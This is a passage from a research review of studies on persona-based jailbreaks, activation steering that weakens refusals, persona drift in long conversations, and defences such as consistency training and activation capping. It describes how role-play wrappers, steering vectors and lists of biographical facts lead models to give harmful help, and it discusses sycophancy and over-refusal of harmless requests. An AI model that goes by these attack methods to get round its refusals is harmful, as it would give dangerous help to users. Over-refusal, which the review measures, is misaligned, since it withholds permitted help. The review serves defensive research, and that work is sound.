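| Dark Triad composite | 31.3% | 66.2% |
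| Low conscientiousness | 41.4% | 29.5% |

The conscientious cooperator was among the safest personas when prompted but the most dangerous when steered. High neuroticism showed the opposite pattern. Some of the Dark Triad composite's answers were garbled, but the cooperator's steered answers were coherent and on topic, so its result can't be explained by the classifier flagging garbled text as unsafe.

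The evidence for a general reversal is weaker. Across all 24 personas, the rank correlation between the two methods was −0.37 (p = 0.074), and several personas were dangerous under both. The four models largely agreed on which personas were worst under system prompting, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.96. That agreement could mislead a developer into thinking the ranking also holds under steering.

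A difference in how strongly steering and system prompting imposed the personas is unlikely to account for the reversal. To compare the two methods, Li and colleagues had another model rate the personality that Llama expressed in answers to 50 everyday prompts. Of the five steering strengths they tried, α = 1 matched system prompting most closely on average across three personas, though 0.75 was a slightly better match for the conscientious cooperator. In a separate test at strengths from 0.25 to 2, the steered cooperator never had a lower attack success rate than low conscientiousness.

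### How steering weakens refusals

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) showed that one direction in the residual stream largely controls whether a model refuses. Li and colleagues compared this direction with the trait vectors in Llama using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The average was −0.16 for conscientiousness, −0.11 for agreeableness, −0.09 for openness, −0.03 for extraversion and +0.08 for neuroticism. So steering towards high conscientiousness moves the activations slightly away from refusal, and steering towards high neuroticism moves them slightly towards it.

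This correctly predicts which end is more dangerous for four of the five traits. The exception is extraversion, with 48.0% for high and 62.5% for low. It doesn't explain why both ends are dangerous. Steering towards low conscientiousness should have strengthened refusal, but the rate was about nine times the neutral rate. The reckless antagonist, whose edit is the reverse of the conscientious cooperator's, still reached 73.0%.

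A simpler explanation for much of the increase is that almost any edit of this size disrupts refusal in Llama, and the direction affects how badly. Steering with random vectors of the same length, as Nadaf did, would test this, but Li and colleagues don't report that control.

Reasoning before answering gave only partial protection. With ten personas assigned by the two kinds of prompt, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gave unsafe answers 17.9% of the time and QwQ-32B 15.2%. Under steering at α = 4, QwQ averaged 9.3% with little difference between personas, but the DeepSeek model gave unsafe answers 60.0% of the time as the conscientious cooperator and 28.8% even as the neutral persona. Li and colleagues attribute the neutral persona's rate to the stronger edit, which is puzzling because their formula applies no edit to a persona with no high or low traits. In a smaller check at α = 1, the cooperator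 gave unsafe answers 51.2% of the time, compared with 33.8% for low conscientiousness.

These results matter most for developers who customise a product by steering the model. A developer who used a prompt to test the conscientious cooperator on Llama would see an attack success rate barely above neutral. If they then steered the model to be more diligent and friendly, it would answer about four in five of the harmful requests. Deliberate misuse is a smaller concern, since anyone who can edit activations can suppress refusal more directly.

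The activations give another reason to doubt that training on prompts can protect a model against steering. For three personas in Llama, the two kinds of prompt produced similar activations (cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.92), but the similarity between system prompting and steering averaged just over 0.5 and fell below 0.2 in some later layers. Consistency training on prompts would seldom expose the model to activations like those steering produces.

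### A hundred rounds in character

Li and colleagues tested each persona on single requests. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) studied conversations of more than 100 rounds. They had seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, play eight fictional characters such as HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat. In each dialogue, the user either interviewed the character about its life and opinions or asked for ordinary help, such as recipes and travel plans.

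The researchers generated each dialogue in advance, cut it off at ten points from beginning to end, and asked the test questions after each cut, because running a new long conversation for every question would have been too expensive. The safety questions came from XSTest, a set of 450 that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that resemble them, such as how to "kill" a Python script.

At the start of the conversations, the characters refused fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones than the same models without a persona. As the conversations went on, refusals of harmful requests rose in both kinds of dialogue, approaching the level without a persona. Refusals of harmless requests rose only in the interviews. For example, Gemma 3 27B, playing a witch from a television drama, at first answered a question about staging a fictional massacre for a TV show, but refused after 102 rounds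 of interview.

The characters' scores on a personality test also moved closer to those of the model without a persona, and 41% fewer word patterns distinguished their answers from its answers. The characters faded faster when users asked for ordinary help. All the dialogues fitted within the models' context windows, so the persona description was still in the models' input at the end. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the description's influence. That fits the rise in refusals of harmful requests, but it doesn't obviously explain the interviews, where the characters refused too many harmless requests at the start and even more later.

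Lu and colleagues found the opposite drift, away from the assistant, in emotional and philosophical conversations. The two findings are compatible if what users say matters more than how long they talk. In Lu and colleagues' data, the latest user message predicted well how close the next answer would be to the assistant persona (R² of 0.53 to 0.77). In one of their conversations, Qwen 3 32B began by playing a broker of inside information and consistently answered unethical questions. Questions about the character's background moved it further from the assistant, while requests for practical explanations brought it back. By the end, it refused a new harmful request in half of the repeated trials.

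*Persistent Personas?* counts only explicit refusals and treats a joke or a digression as an answer, so its refusal rates don't show how often attacks succeeded. When a user asked how to snipe a politician, Gemma 3 4B, playing the sitcom manager Michael Scott, talked about exposing the politician's failings. That answer counts against the model's safety although it gives no help with violence, so some of the later rise in refusals may reflect a change in manner. The longest dialogues also have more rounds than 99.99% of the conversations in WildChat, a large collection of real chats.

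### Holding activations near the assistant

If a model is safer near its default persona, a developer could try to keep it there without retraining. Lu and colleagues do this with activation capping. They first compute an "assistant axis" at each layer by taking the model's average activation as the default assistant and subtracting its average activation in fully played roles. Then, as the model processes each token, they apply

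h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activation h lies along it, and the threshold τ is the lowest value of ⟨h, v⟩ allowed. If τ is 5, an activation at 7 stays as it is, because the minimum of 7 − 5 and 0 is 0. For an activation at 3, the minimum of 3 − 5 and 0 is −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises it to 5. Ordinary steering would push both activations by the same amount.

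Lu and colleagues set the capping threshold τ at the 25th percentile of the values in 912,000 answers, some from the default assistant and some in other roles. Capping worked best on eight of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. It reduced harmful answers to persona prompts by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. When they replayed conversations in which the models had encouraged delusions or suicidal thoughts, the capped models responded more cautiously.

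The 60% reduction is relative, so given how often these persona prompts succeeded without capping, it would still leave an attack success rate of roughly 26% to 35%. The 60% estimate is also probably somewhat optimistic, because Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the threshold using the same tests on which they report the result. The four capability tests don't measure over-refusal or show whether a capped model can still play a harmless villain convincingly, although Qwen did keep the broker's role under capping while refusing or redirecting the unethical requests.

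Capping may also work less well outside English. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed the axis separately in 31 languages for Qwen3-32B. Cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish, compared with 0.97 between two separate English runs. In all 30 other languages, the default assistant's average position was below the English threshold. A cap set in English would therefore alter ordinary answers in those languages, most of all in languages with little text on the web. Yoo and colleagues did not run the cap, so its effect on the answers is unknown.

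They tested ordinary steering on a persona prompt translated into nine languages. Steering towards the assistant reduced the rate of clear, useful help with harmful requests from 51.1% to 22.9%. Using each language's own axis instead of the English one made little difference to behaviour. When they steered away from the assistant, it increased harmful help by only 2.1 percentage points. The axis seems to carry over between languages better than the threshold does.

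### Testing a defence

Experimenters should test a defence against unsafe personas under both prompting and steering. The prompts should include personas built from biographical facts and personas found by automated search, as well as named characters and personality descriptions. For steering, they should set the strength separately for each model by measuring how strongly it expresses the persona. Otherwise, a low attack success rate could mean that the model never took on the persona. They should also steer with random vectors for comparison. Results should cover the worst personas as well as the average, because the average can hide a case like the competitive achiever.

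Tests over long conversations have to put the undefended model through the same dialogues as the defended one. Suppose attack success in the undefended model falls from 40% at the start to 15% after 50 rounds, and the defended model scores 12% after 50 rounds. Comparing 12% with 40% would attribute a 28-point drop to the defence, which contributed only three points. The dialogues should also include users who keep bringing the character back, because requests for ordinary help tend to weaken a persona even without a defence.

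The same test should include harmless requests, made at several points in the conversation with the persona still in place. The undefended characters in *Persistent Personas?* already refused too many harmless requests, so a defence could look safe by making them refuse even more. Judges should label harm and refusal separately, because a model that stays in character and steers the user towards something legal has neither refused nor done harm. A test that records only refusals would count that response as a failure.

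## Gemma and Gemini trained to ignore role-play and other added text

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) was first used on a milder problem than unsafe personas. When a user hints at the answer to a question, a chatbot often gives that answer and argues for it without mentioning the hint. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to reason as it would without the hint. A team at Google DeepMind later used the same method to defend Gemma and Gemini models against role-play and other text that people add to harmful requests.

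### Hints in multiple-choice questions

Chua and colleagues collected GPT-3.5's answers to about 10,000 multiple-choice prompts, half of them with step-by-step reasoning. They then added text in which the user suggested an answer, and fine-tuned the model to give its original response anyway. They picked the suggested answer at random, so it was sometimes right. If it had always been wrong, the model could have learned to avoid whatever the user suggested.

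They measured the effect by comparing how often the model chose a particular wrong answer with and without a hint pointing to it. On new sets of questions, the difference fell from 23 percentage points to 3, a reduction of 86%. For eight other kinds of bias absent from training, the average difference fell from 43 points to 27, a reduction of 37%. Some of this second reduction came from fine-tuning itself, since the average fell only to 38 points in a control model trained on its own answers to unaltered questions.

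The 37% reduction came from training on dozens of paraphrases of the hint, compared with a 20% reduction from training on only one version.

The training did not make the model more consistent in general. When the order of two answers was swapped, the original model changed its choice of the better one 51% of the time, and the trained model 49%. The trained model was also no more consistent when questions were reworded. Chua and colleagues suggest that order is a harder case because the prompt contains no added text for the model to ignore. There is also no clean version of the prompt, because the answers have to come in some order. A persona description is easier to handle because an experimenter can delete it from the prompt. The gradual drift that Lu and colleagues saw in long emotional conversations is more like the order problem, because no single passage causes it.

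### BCT step by step

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied BCT to four open Gemma models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The procedure is short:

1. Give the model a clean prompt and save its answer.
2. Add text to that prompt, such as a user's opinion or an instruction to play a character, to make the wrapped prompt.
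3. Pair the wrapped prompt with the saved answer.
4. Fine-tune the model on these pairs for one epoch, meaning one pass through the data.

*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) gives the loss as

L(θ) = −Σ log π_θ(y | x)

Here y is the saved answer, x is a wrapped prompt, and π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives that answer to that prompt. The sum runs over the wrapped versions. Since a model generates one token at a time, the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. If the first token of a refusal has a probability of 0.1 under the wrapped prompt, it adds 2.30 to the loss, which falls to 0.11 once training raises that probability to 0.9.

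Averaged over many saved answers, this loss equals the KL divergence with the clean prompt as the reference, plus a term that training can't change. BCT can therefore reinforce a model's bad answers, as in the opening section's second worked example.

### Matching activations

Irpan and colleagues also introduced activation consistency training (ACT), the residual-stream method. They first used activation patching to test whether matching activations would help. They recorded Gemma 2 2B's activations on a clean multiple-choice question, then substituted them while the model processed the same question with a wrong answer suggested by the user. The model avoided the user's answer 49% of the time without patching and 86% of the time with it. Patching a single layer gave only 65%, so they chose to match every layer.

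It is slightly unclear which patching method produced the 86%. The paper's main text describes patching every position in the prompt, but Irpan and colleagues write in an accompanying blog post that they patched only the final tokens that the two prompts share.

Patching isn't a practical defence, because it requires a clean version of whatever the user has sent. ACT instead trains the model to produce the clean activations by itself, with this loss:

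ℓ = mean over t and l of ‖ h_θ,t,l(wrapped) − sg( h_θ₀,t,l(clean) ) ‖²

The vector h is the residual-stream activation at token t and layer l, θ denotes the parameters during training, and θ₀ the parameters before training. The double bars with the exponent represent squared distance. If an activation had only two numbers, (3, 1) on the clean prompt and (1, 2) on the wrapped one, the squared distance would be 4 + 1 = 5.

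The letters sg stand for stop-gradient, an instruction to treat the clean activations as fixed numbers, so that training moves only the wrapped side.

The two prompts have different lengths, so their tokens don't line up. In early experiments, training on all positions made the model's behaviour diverge. Irpan and colleagues therefore compared activations only over the longest run of identical tokens at the end of both prompts. When a persona description comes first and the request comes last, this run still includes the whole request. The description can influence the activations of every token in the run, because each token's activations depend on the tokens before it.

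If the wrapper also adds text after the request, the shared run may be no more than a marker for the end of the prompt. Irpan and colleagues say that this weakened ACT against such attacks, though it still helped. (Two variants by Gautam and colleagues, MLPCT and AttCT, match the states inside the MLP blocks or the attention weights instead.)

### Results on sycophancy

Irpan and colleagues also compared two other kinds of training. The first, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses two answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. They used the model's answer to the clean prompt as the preferred one and its answer to the wrapped prompt as the other. The second was ordinary fine-tuning on answers from an older model, GPT-3.5, taken from Chua and colleagues' experiment.

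This is how often each model avoided a wrong answer that the user had suggested:

| Model | Untrained | BCT | ACT | DPO | Older answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 72.0% | 61.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 71.9% | 70.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.1% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 72.5% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 73.0% | 81.4% |

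BCT and ACT each improved the Gemma models by roughly 10 to 15 points. Gemini had less room to improve, and its gain from ACT is within the margin of error. DPO did best on the smallest model but made Gemini more sycophantic.

ACT also fell well short of patching on Gemma 2 2B. It reached 64%, compared with 86% when the experimenters inserted the clean activations directly. Patching may have covered more of the prompt, but the gap suggests the training only partly reproduced the clean activations.

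### The jailbreak experiment

For the second experiment, Irpan and colleagues took harmful instructions from the standard HarmBench collection and wrapped them in other text. Some wrappers asked the model to play a role, some added text before or after the instruction, and some hid it in a long list of harmless requests. They kept a pair of clean and wrapped prompts only if the model refused the clean one and complied with the wrapped one. This left between 830 and 1,330 pairs, depending on how readily the model refused before training.

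The researchers tested the trained models on attacks from ClearHarm (1,068 prompts) and part of WildGuardTest (2,040 prompts), using some kinds of wrapper from training and some new ones. They measured over-refusal on 86 harmless prompts from XSTest and 105 from WildJailbreak, all chosen because they look harmful. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the answers. The researchers checked its judgments on a sample weighted towards hard cases, and agreed with 91% of them about harmful answers but only 79% about refusals of harmless requests.

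On Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT cut the attack success rate on ClearHarm from 67.8% to 2.9%. The table below averages the two attack sets and the two harmless sets, for Gemini and for the largest Gemma 3 model:

| Training | Gemini: attack success | Gemini: harmless answered | Gemma 3 27B: attack success | Gemma 3 27B: harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 93.8% | 66.0% | 95.1% |
| BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% | 14.7% | 91.2% |
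| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% | 47.5% | 97.1% |
| DPO | 5.8% | 73.8% | 9.9% | 81.1% |
| Older answers | 12.6% | 85.1% | 11.8% | 76.6% |

BCT defended against attacks much better than ACT, the other consistency method, but reduced ordinary helpfulness more. DPO defended as well as BCT on Gemini and better on Gemma 3 27B, but models trained with it refused more harmless requests. The sets of harmless requests are small, so those figures are rough. The 95% interval for BCT on Gemini runs from 66.5% to 83.8%.

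ACT was more effective against ClearHarm attacks on the older Gemma 2 27B, where it cut their success rate from 71.3% to 13.5% with no drop in harmless requests answered. On Gemma 3 27B, it cut the rate only from 76.4% to 56.3%. Irpan and colleagues don't explain the difference.

The two methods also change a model in different ways. When Irpan and colleagues tracked both losses in Gemma 3 4B during sycophancy training, BCT moved the wrapped and clean activations further apart, while ACT barely changed BCT's loss. Combining the methods on Gemini gave about the same results as BCT alone, with 6.6% attack success and 75.7% of harmless requests answered, despite the hope that their differences would make the combination better than either method. ACT may have contributed very little to the combination because its loss had a weight of only 0.0001, the setting that worked best for ACT alone.

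### Ignoring the wrapper or reacting to it

The results suggest that BCT did not simply teach Gemini to ignore added text. If it had, Gemini should have answered harmless requests in jailbreak-like wrappers about as often as plain ones. After training, the share of harmless prompts Gemini answered fell from 89.5% to 77.9% on XSTest, where they merely sound dangerous, and from 98.1% to 73.1% on WildJailbreak, where they imitate the style of attacks. Gemma 3 27B showed a similar but smaller effect, with no change on XSTest and a drop from 97.1% to 89.4% on WildJailbreak.

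A likely reason is that every wrapped prompt in the training data was paired with a refusal, so a model could reduce the loss by treating the wrapper itself as a sign to refuse. This would protect against attacks just as well as ignoring the wrapper, but it would also lead the model to refuse users who want it to play a harmless villain.

Irpan and colleagues note that some BCT runs gave up a little safety for fewer refusals. They expect that adding examples of helpful answers to harmless prompts that look suspicious would fix the over-refusal, but they did not test this. The same procedure could supply these examples by wrapping harmless requests as well as harmful ones and training on the answers to the unwrapped versions of both. The loss would then penalize a model for refusing a harmless request because it contained a role-play instruction.

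### Fresh answers and stale ones

The main practical argument for BCT is about where the training answers come from. Developers often reuse a fixed set of model answers, which Irpan and colleagues say can become stale in two ways. Specification staleness occurs when the developer's rules have changed since the answers were written. If the developer now wants the model to explain its refusals, training on curt old refusals teaches it to leave the explanation out. Capability staleness occurs when the answers come from a weaker model, and training on them makes the new model worse.

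BCT avoids specification staleness by design, as long as the developer repeats the procedure after each change. The experiments address only capability staleness, and the evidence is mixed. Fine-tuning Gemini on the GPT-3.5 answers cut its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 90.3% to 66.4%, while BCT cut it only to 89.1%. But GPT-3.5 was much older and weaker than Gemini 2.5 Flash, and few developers would choose to train on its answers.

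The jailbreak experiment was closer to normal practice, since the older answers came from the previous generation of the same family. On Gemma 3 27B, BCT gave a better balance than training on the older answers, with slightly more successful attacks but far fewer refusals of harmless requests. On Gemini, training on the older answers arguably worked better. Irpan and colleagues chose between training runs by the harmonic mean of safety and helpfulness, which, calculated from the averages in the table, is 0.86 for the older answers and 0.84 for BCT. Models trained on the older answers scored only 0.5 to 1.6 points lower on MMLU than those trained with BCT.

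So the case for BCT rests more on convenience than on better results. Irpan and colleagues recommend it because it simplifies training. Unlike ACT, it also doesn't need access to activations.

Public accounts of newer models are too general to show whether any developer has adopted the recommendation. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* lists supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as ways to keep models within its safety policies. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, finds similar methods in the safety report for Google's newest model and complains that Google keeps the details vague. Anthropic describes aligning its Claude models with synthetic documents, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. BCT is a form of supervised fine-tuning, so these descriptions are compatible with its use but don't confirm it.

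Fine-tuning of this kind may strongly affect Gemini's behaviour. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that most of the safety-relevant behaviour its researchers examined came from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, rather than from reinforcement learning. They caution that this may not apply to other model families or to later versions of Gemini.

### Consistently unsafe

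Irpan and colleagues warn that their methods assume the model behaves well on the clean prompt, and that training can make a model "consistently *unsafe*". They therefore removed every pair in which the model had complied with the plain harmful request. They also removed pairs in which the model already refused the wrapped prompt, which concentrated the training on cases that needed fixing.

Suppose the two models in the opening section's example each receive 1,000 harmful requests, in both plain and wrapped form, and each complies with 600 of the wrapped ones. The first model refuses 980 of the plain requests, so the filter keeps at least 580 pairs. The second refuses only 300 of the plain requests, so the filter keeps at most 300 pairs, all of which teach refusal. The filter therefore prevents the rise in attack success in that example. But the filtered data has no examples that train the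 model to refuse a plain request, so the second model may well keep complying with most plain requests.

A filter also makes the method less automatic. Someone has to choose the harmful requests, design the wrappers and decide what counts as a safe answer. That decision is manageable when the safe answer is a refusal, which a judge model can usually recognise, but harder when the fault is subtle. Chua and colleagues deliberately trained on GPT-3.5's clean answers without checking whether they were right, because they wanted a method that works where no one knows the right answer. Without a check, training can worsen a model that already misbehaves. Africa and Mani found that consistency training generally made sycophantic models more sycophantic.

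### Role-play as one wrapper among several

These experiments are encouraging about personas, but they don't measure role-play separately. Irpan and colleagues report one attack success rate for all wrappers, so a low average could hide a weakness to role-play. On ClearHarm, 2.9% of 1,068 prompts is about 31 successful attacks. If a tenth of the prompts used role-play and accounted for all 31 successes, the rate for role-play would be about 29%. Nothing suggests that the successes were so concentrated, but the published figures don't rule it out. They also don't separate new kinds of wrapper from familiar ones.

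The tests also measure only whether the model gave harmful help or refused, not whether it took on the character. Irpan and colleagues read some of the answers and found that, after BCT, Gemini tended to drop the role and refuse in a stock phrase. After ACT, it more often kept the character's voice while giving the user nothing useful, or refused with a fuller explanation. The researchers suggest that BCT pushes the model towards particular words, while ACT leaves it more freedom in how to respond. For a product in which users want characters, ACT's answers would be preferable if it stopped more of the attacks. But this comparison rests on examples, and the researchers don't report how often each kind of answer occurred.

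Both attack sets were fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can adapt to the defence. Han and colleagues tested adaptive attacks on three open models. They used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended model, rewarding it for drawing out harmful answers. Their on-policy version of consistency training, in which the model learns from its own answers to the wrapped prompt, still blocked close to 99% of attacks on harmful requests not seen in training. BCT-style fine-tuning blocked fewer. An attacker who adapts would therefore probably succeed more often than the 2.9% measured on ClearHarm.

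The wrappers in the Gemma and Gemini experiment were attempts to get around a refusal, and many are recognizable as such. A model could learn to recognize these attempts without becoming more consistent in its own character. It would have far fewer signs to recognize when a persona emerges from a list of innocuous facts.

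## Forty-four personas built from biographical facts

A list of ordinary facts about a person, such as where they were born, what they liked to eat and who their relatives were, can lead a language model to answer as that person. If the facts describe a dictator, the model may give a dictator's answers to questions about politics and morality, even though none of the facts were about those subjects.

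Gautam and colleagues trace this effect to *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 90 question-and-answer pairs about a historical figure. Each pair was harmless and did not reveal who the figure was, yet the models took on the figure's persona in unrelated conversations. Later work produced the same effect by putting biographical facts in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. Gautam and colleagues tested whether consistency training could stop models from adopting personas from these prompts, using 44 figures ranging from Hitler and Voldemort to Gandhi and Marie Curie.

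### How harmless facts add up

A single fact is weak evidence about who is speaking, but the evidence accumulates quickly. Suppose a model starts with odds of a million to one against the speaker being a particular person, and each fact is ten times as likely to be true of that person as of anyone else. Each fact multiplies the odds in that person's favour by ten. After four facts the odds are still 100 to 1 against, after six they are even, and after eight they are 100 to 1 in favour.

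Real facts overlap, so this is only an illustration. It shows how a persona could appear quite suddenly as the list of facts grows, and why a filter that checks each fact separately would block none of them.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) asked whether a persona also changes what the model represents as true (*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*). They used linear probes, simple classifiers that score a statement as true or false from the model's activations. For 15 historical personas in Llama 3.3 70B, they compared false statements the figure would have believed with false statements on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. The statements Darwin would have believed include the claim that light travels through an aether.

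Putting 32 biographical facts in the prompt widened the gap between the probe's scores for the two kinds by 0.46. A system prompt that described the figure outright widened it by 0.86. Neither neutral facts nor facts mixed from several people reproduced the effect, so the list apparently has to point to one person.

Sturgeon and colleagues nevertheless regard the change as shallow. The falsehoods a figure would have believed rise relative to other falsehoods, but the model's own beliefs about the facts mostly stay the same. The clearest evidence comes from models fine-tuned to play the personas, measured on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one. Fine-tuning raised the figure's false beliefs by only 0.05, whereas falsehoods about historical atrocities rose by 0.28 in a model with emergent misalignment.

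If personas built from facts mostly change how a model speaks, a defence has less to repair than after harmful fine-tuning. But the historical probes test factual beliefs, and a model can represent the aether theory as false and still recommend silencing opponents. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may also respond to how plausible a statement is in context.

### Matching MLP states and attention weights

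BCT trains a model to give its clean-prompt answer, and ACT trains it to reproduce its clean-prompt residual stream. Gautam and colleagues added two methods that match states inside the layers. In each transformer layer, attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block then processes each token separately.

MLP consistency training (MLPCT) compares the states inside the MLP blocks. In the models they studied, a block first expands its input x into a longer vector:

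h(x) = SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)

The two W's are matrices of learned weights. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A further matrix then compresses h back to the size of the residual stream. MLPCT compares h just before that step:

L_MLPCT = mean over layers and shared tokens of [ 1 − cos( h_wrapped, h_clean ) ]

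The earlier ACT example used the vectors (3, 1) for the clean prompt and (1, 2) for the wrapped one. Their cosine similarity is 5 / (√10 × √5) ≈ 0.71, so the loss is 0.29. If the wrapped vector were (6, 2), the loss would be zero, because only direction matters and (6, 2) points in the same direction as (3, 1). ACT's squared distance between those two vectors would be 10.

Gautam and colleagues froze the MLP weights and trained LoRA adapters only on the attention matrices, so MLPCT can change an MLP block's output only by changing what attention passes to it.

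Attention consistency training (AttCT) works on the attention weights. A layer has several attention heads, and for each token a head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the tokens before it. AttCT compares these divisions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD):

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

L_AttCT = mean over layers, heads and shared tokens of JSD( A_clean, A_wrapped )

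Suppose a head gives two tokens weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on the clean prompt, but 0.5 each on the wrapped one. M is then (0.7, 0.3), and the JSD is (0.116 + 0.087) / 2 ≈ 0.10 nats. Unlike KL divergence, JSD is the same in either direction. It can't exceed ln 2, about 0.69, even when a token has no weight on one of the prompts. Gautam and colleagues chose it after comparing seven losses, some of which became unstable.

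They chose these details by testing on sycophancy in the small Gemma 3 4B model. MLPCT with cosine distance removed 87% of the bias caused by a user's hint, compared with 69% for squared distance. Training all four attention matrices instead of two raised the reduction to 93%. The best settings for sycophancy may not be the best for personas.

### Training on one figure and testing on 44

The 24 harmful personas were 14 historical figures, such as Stalin and Pol Pot, and 10 fictional villains. The 20 benign ones were mostly scientists, political leaders and artists. All the training used facts about a single figure, Hitler.

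For each of 200 training pairs, Gautam and colleagues drew a question from a pool of 19. The clean prompt contained only the question, while the wrapped prompt put 4 to 32 facts before it in a randomly chosen layout. The researchers mixed in 200 ordinary instructions to preserve general ability. Training with each of the four methods took about 12 minutes on one graphics processor.

They then tested every persona with 0, 4, 16 and 32 facts, using four questions that the model answered three times each. They asked for its name, what it was known for, what it would do as ruler of the world, and whether it would choose 100 strangers or absolute power. They used GPT-4 Turbo to judge whether the model was speaking as the persona and to score its answers to the last two questions, which tested its values, for alignment from 0 to 100, where higher is safer.

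With no facts in the prompt, the untrained model adopted no persona and its alignment score was 100. These are the averages at 32 facts:

| Training | Harmful personas: identity adoption | Harmful personas: alignment | Benign personas: identity adoption | Benign personas: alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 11 | 97% | 90 |
| BCT | 0% | 100 | 0% | 100 |
| MLPCT | 0% | 100 | 0% | 60 |
| AttCT | 49% | 49 | 52% | 98 |
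| ACT | 39% | 69 | 49% | 96 |

BCT and MLPCT eliminated all 24 harmful personas, 23 of which were not in the training data. AttCT and ACT roughly halved identity adoption. Most of the reported averages are within about three points of those calculated from the results for individual personas. The exception is ACT on benign personas, where the individual results average 44% for identity adoption and 92 for alignment.

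A model can adopt a figure's values without claiming to be that figure, or claim the identity without adopting the values. Given the facts about Hitler, the untrained model spoke as him in only half of its answers about identity, the lowest rate of any persona, but its alignment score was 0. After AttCT, the model adopted Rasputin's identity every time and scored 96 for alignment. Judging a defence only by identity adoption could therefore make it look much better or worse than it is.

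ACT's results varied widely between personas. Gautam and colleagues think it suppressed figures with an explicit ideology, such as Hitler, Saddam Hussein and Gaddafi, but not figures defined mainly by their life stories, such as Attila and Genghis Khan. The other results don't fit this explanation well. ACT left Mao and Mussolini at 50%, but completely suppressed Darwin and Pythagoras. With so few answers per persona, much of the pattern may be chance.

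### Choosing between the methods

In a blog post about the work, Gautam, Shah and colleagues recommend matching internal states when added text causes the failure and every token concerned has a clean counterpart, and training on outputs when the failure develops over the whole response. BCT, which trains on outputs, gave the best result for persona facts placed before a question, and the paper puts these facts in the second group. Yet they seem to belong to the first, because the facts are added text and the question appears in both prompts. The paper gives no independent test that a developer could have used to classify them in advance.

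The methods' internal effects don't predict the ranking either. Gautam and colleagues measured how each method shifted activations in Gemma 3 4B after sycophancy training. The shifts from ACT, MLPCT and AttCT pointed in similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.75 to 0.79 in a middle layer, while BCT's shift was unrelated to theirs. On harmful personas, however, MLPCT matched BCT, and ACT and AttCT were far behind. If the sycophancy pattern held for personas, one would expect the three internal methods to perform alike and BCT to differ from them.

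The training settings may account for some of these differences. The paper describes one recipe for all four methods in the persona experiment. Its peak learning rate is about 67 times higher than in the experiments that tuned MLPCT and AttCT (the learning rate sets the size of each training step). A rate that suits BCT could be too high or too low for a loss on a very different scale. According to the abstract of the workshop version by Gautam and colleagues, consistency helps only when what is being matched suits the failure, which is a more cautious claim than the full paper makes.

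### Why Gandhi worked as well as Hitler

Gautam and colleagues also trained a BCT model on facts about Gandhi. Like the model trained on Hitler, it showed no identity adoption and scored 100 on alignment for all 44 personas.

This is because BCT gets each training answer by showing the model only the question, so the answer doesn't depend on whom the facts describe. Training then rewards the model for answering as though the facts were absent. When asked its name, for example, the model should give its own name whether the facts point to Hitler or to Gandhi.

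Gemini may have treated the added text as a warning in the jailbreak experiment, but the Gandhi model's success rules out that shortcut here. The training answers were ordinary, and facts about Gandhi contain little to warn against, so the model can't have succeeded by learning to recognise evil people. A developer could therefore train against persona facts without predicting which villain an attacker will choose, or including any facts about villains in the training data.

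But both runs reached the best possible score, so they can't show whether one figure is slightly better for training than the other. The tests used 64 combinations of template and surrounding text, apparently the same ones as the training prompts, so the model may have learned only to disregard a block of biographical facts in these familiar layouts. Facts scattered through a long conversation, or hidden in a letter that the user asks the model to edit, would be a harder test.

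### Familiar questions and few answers

All four test questions were also among the 19 training questions. If the questions were drawn at random, about 42 of the 200 training pairs would have used one of them, and the model was trained on every pair three times. BCT therefore directly trained the model to answer these questions after a list of facts. The results are good evidence that the training carries over to new people, but much weaker evidence that it carries over to new questions.

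The paper reports no control for this in the persona experiment. A control could fine-tune a model on the same clean questions and answers, with no facts in the prompts. If that model also kept its own name when given facts about Stalin, practice on the questions would explain part of the effect. With a control like this, Chua and colleagues traced part of their improvement to fine-tuning.

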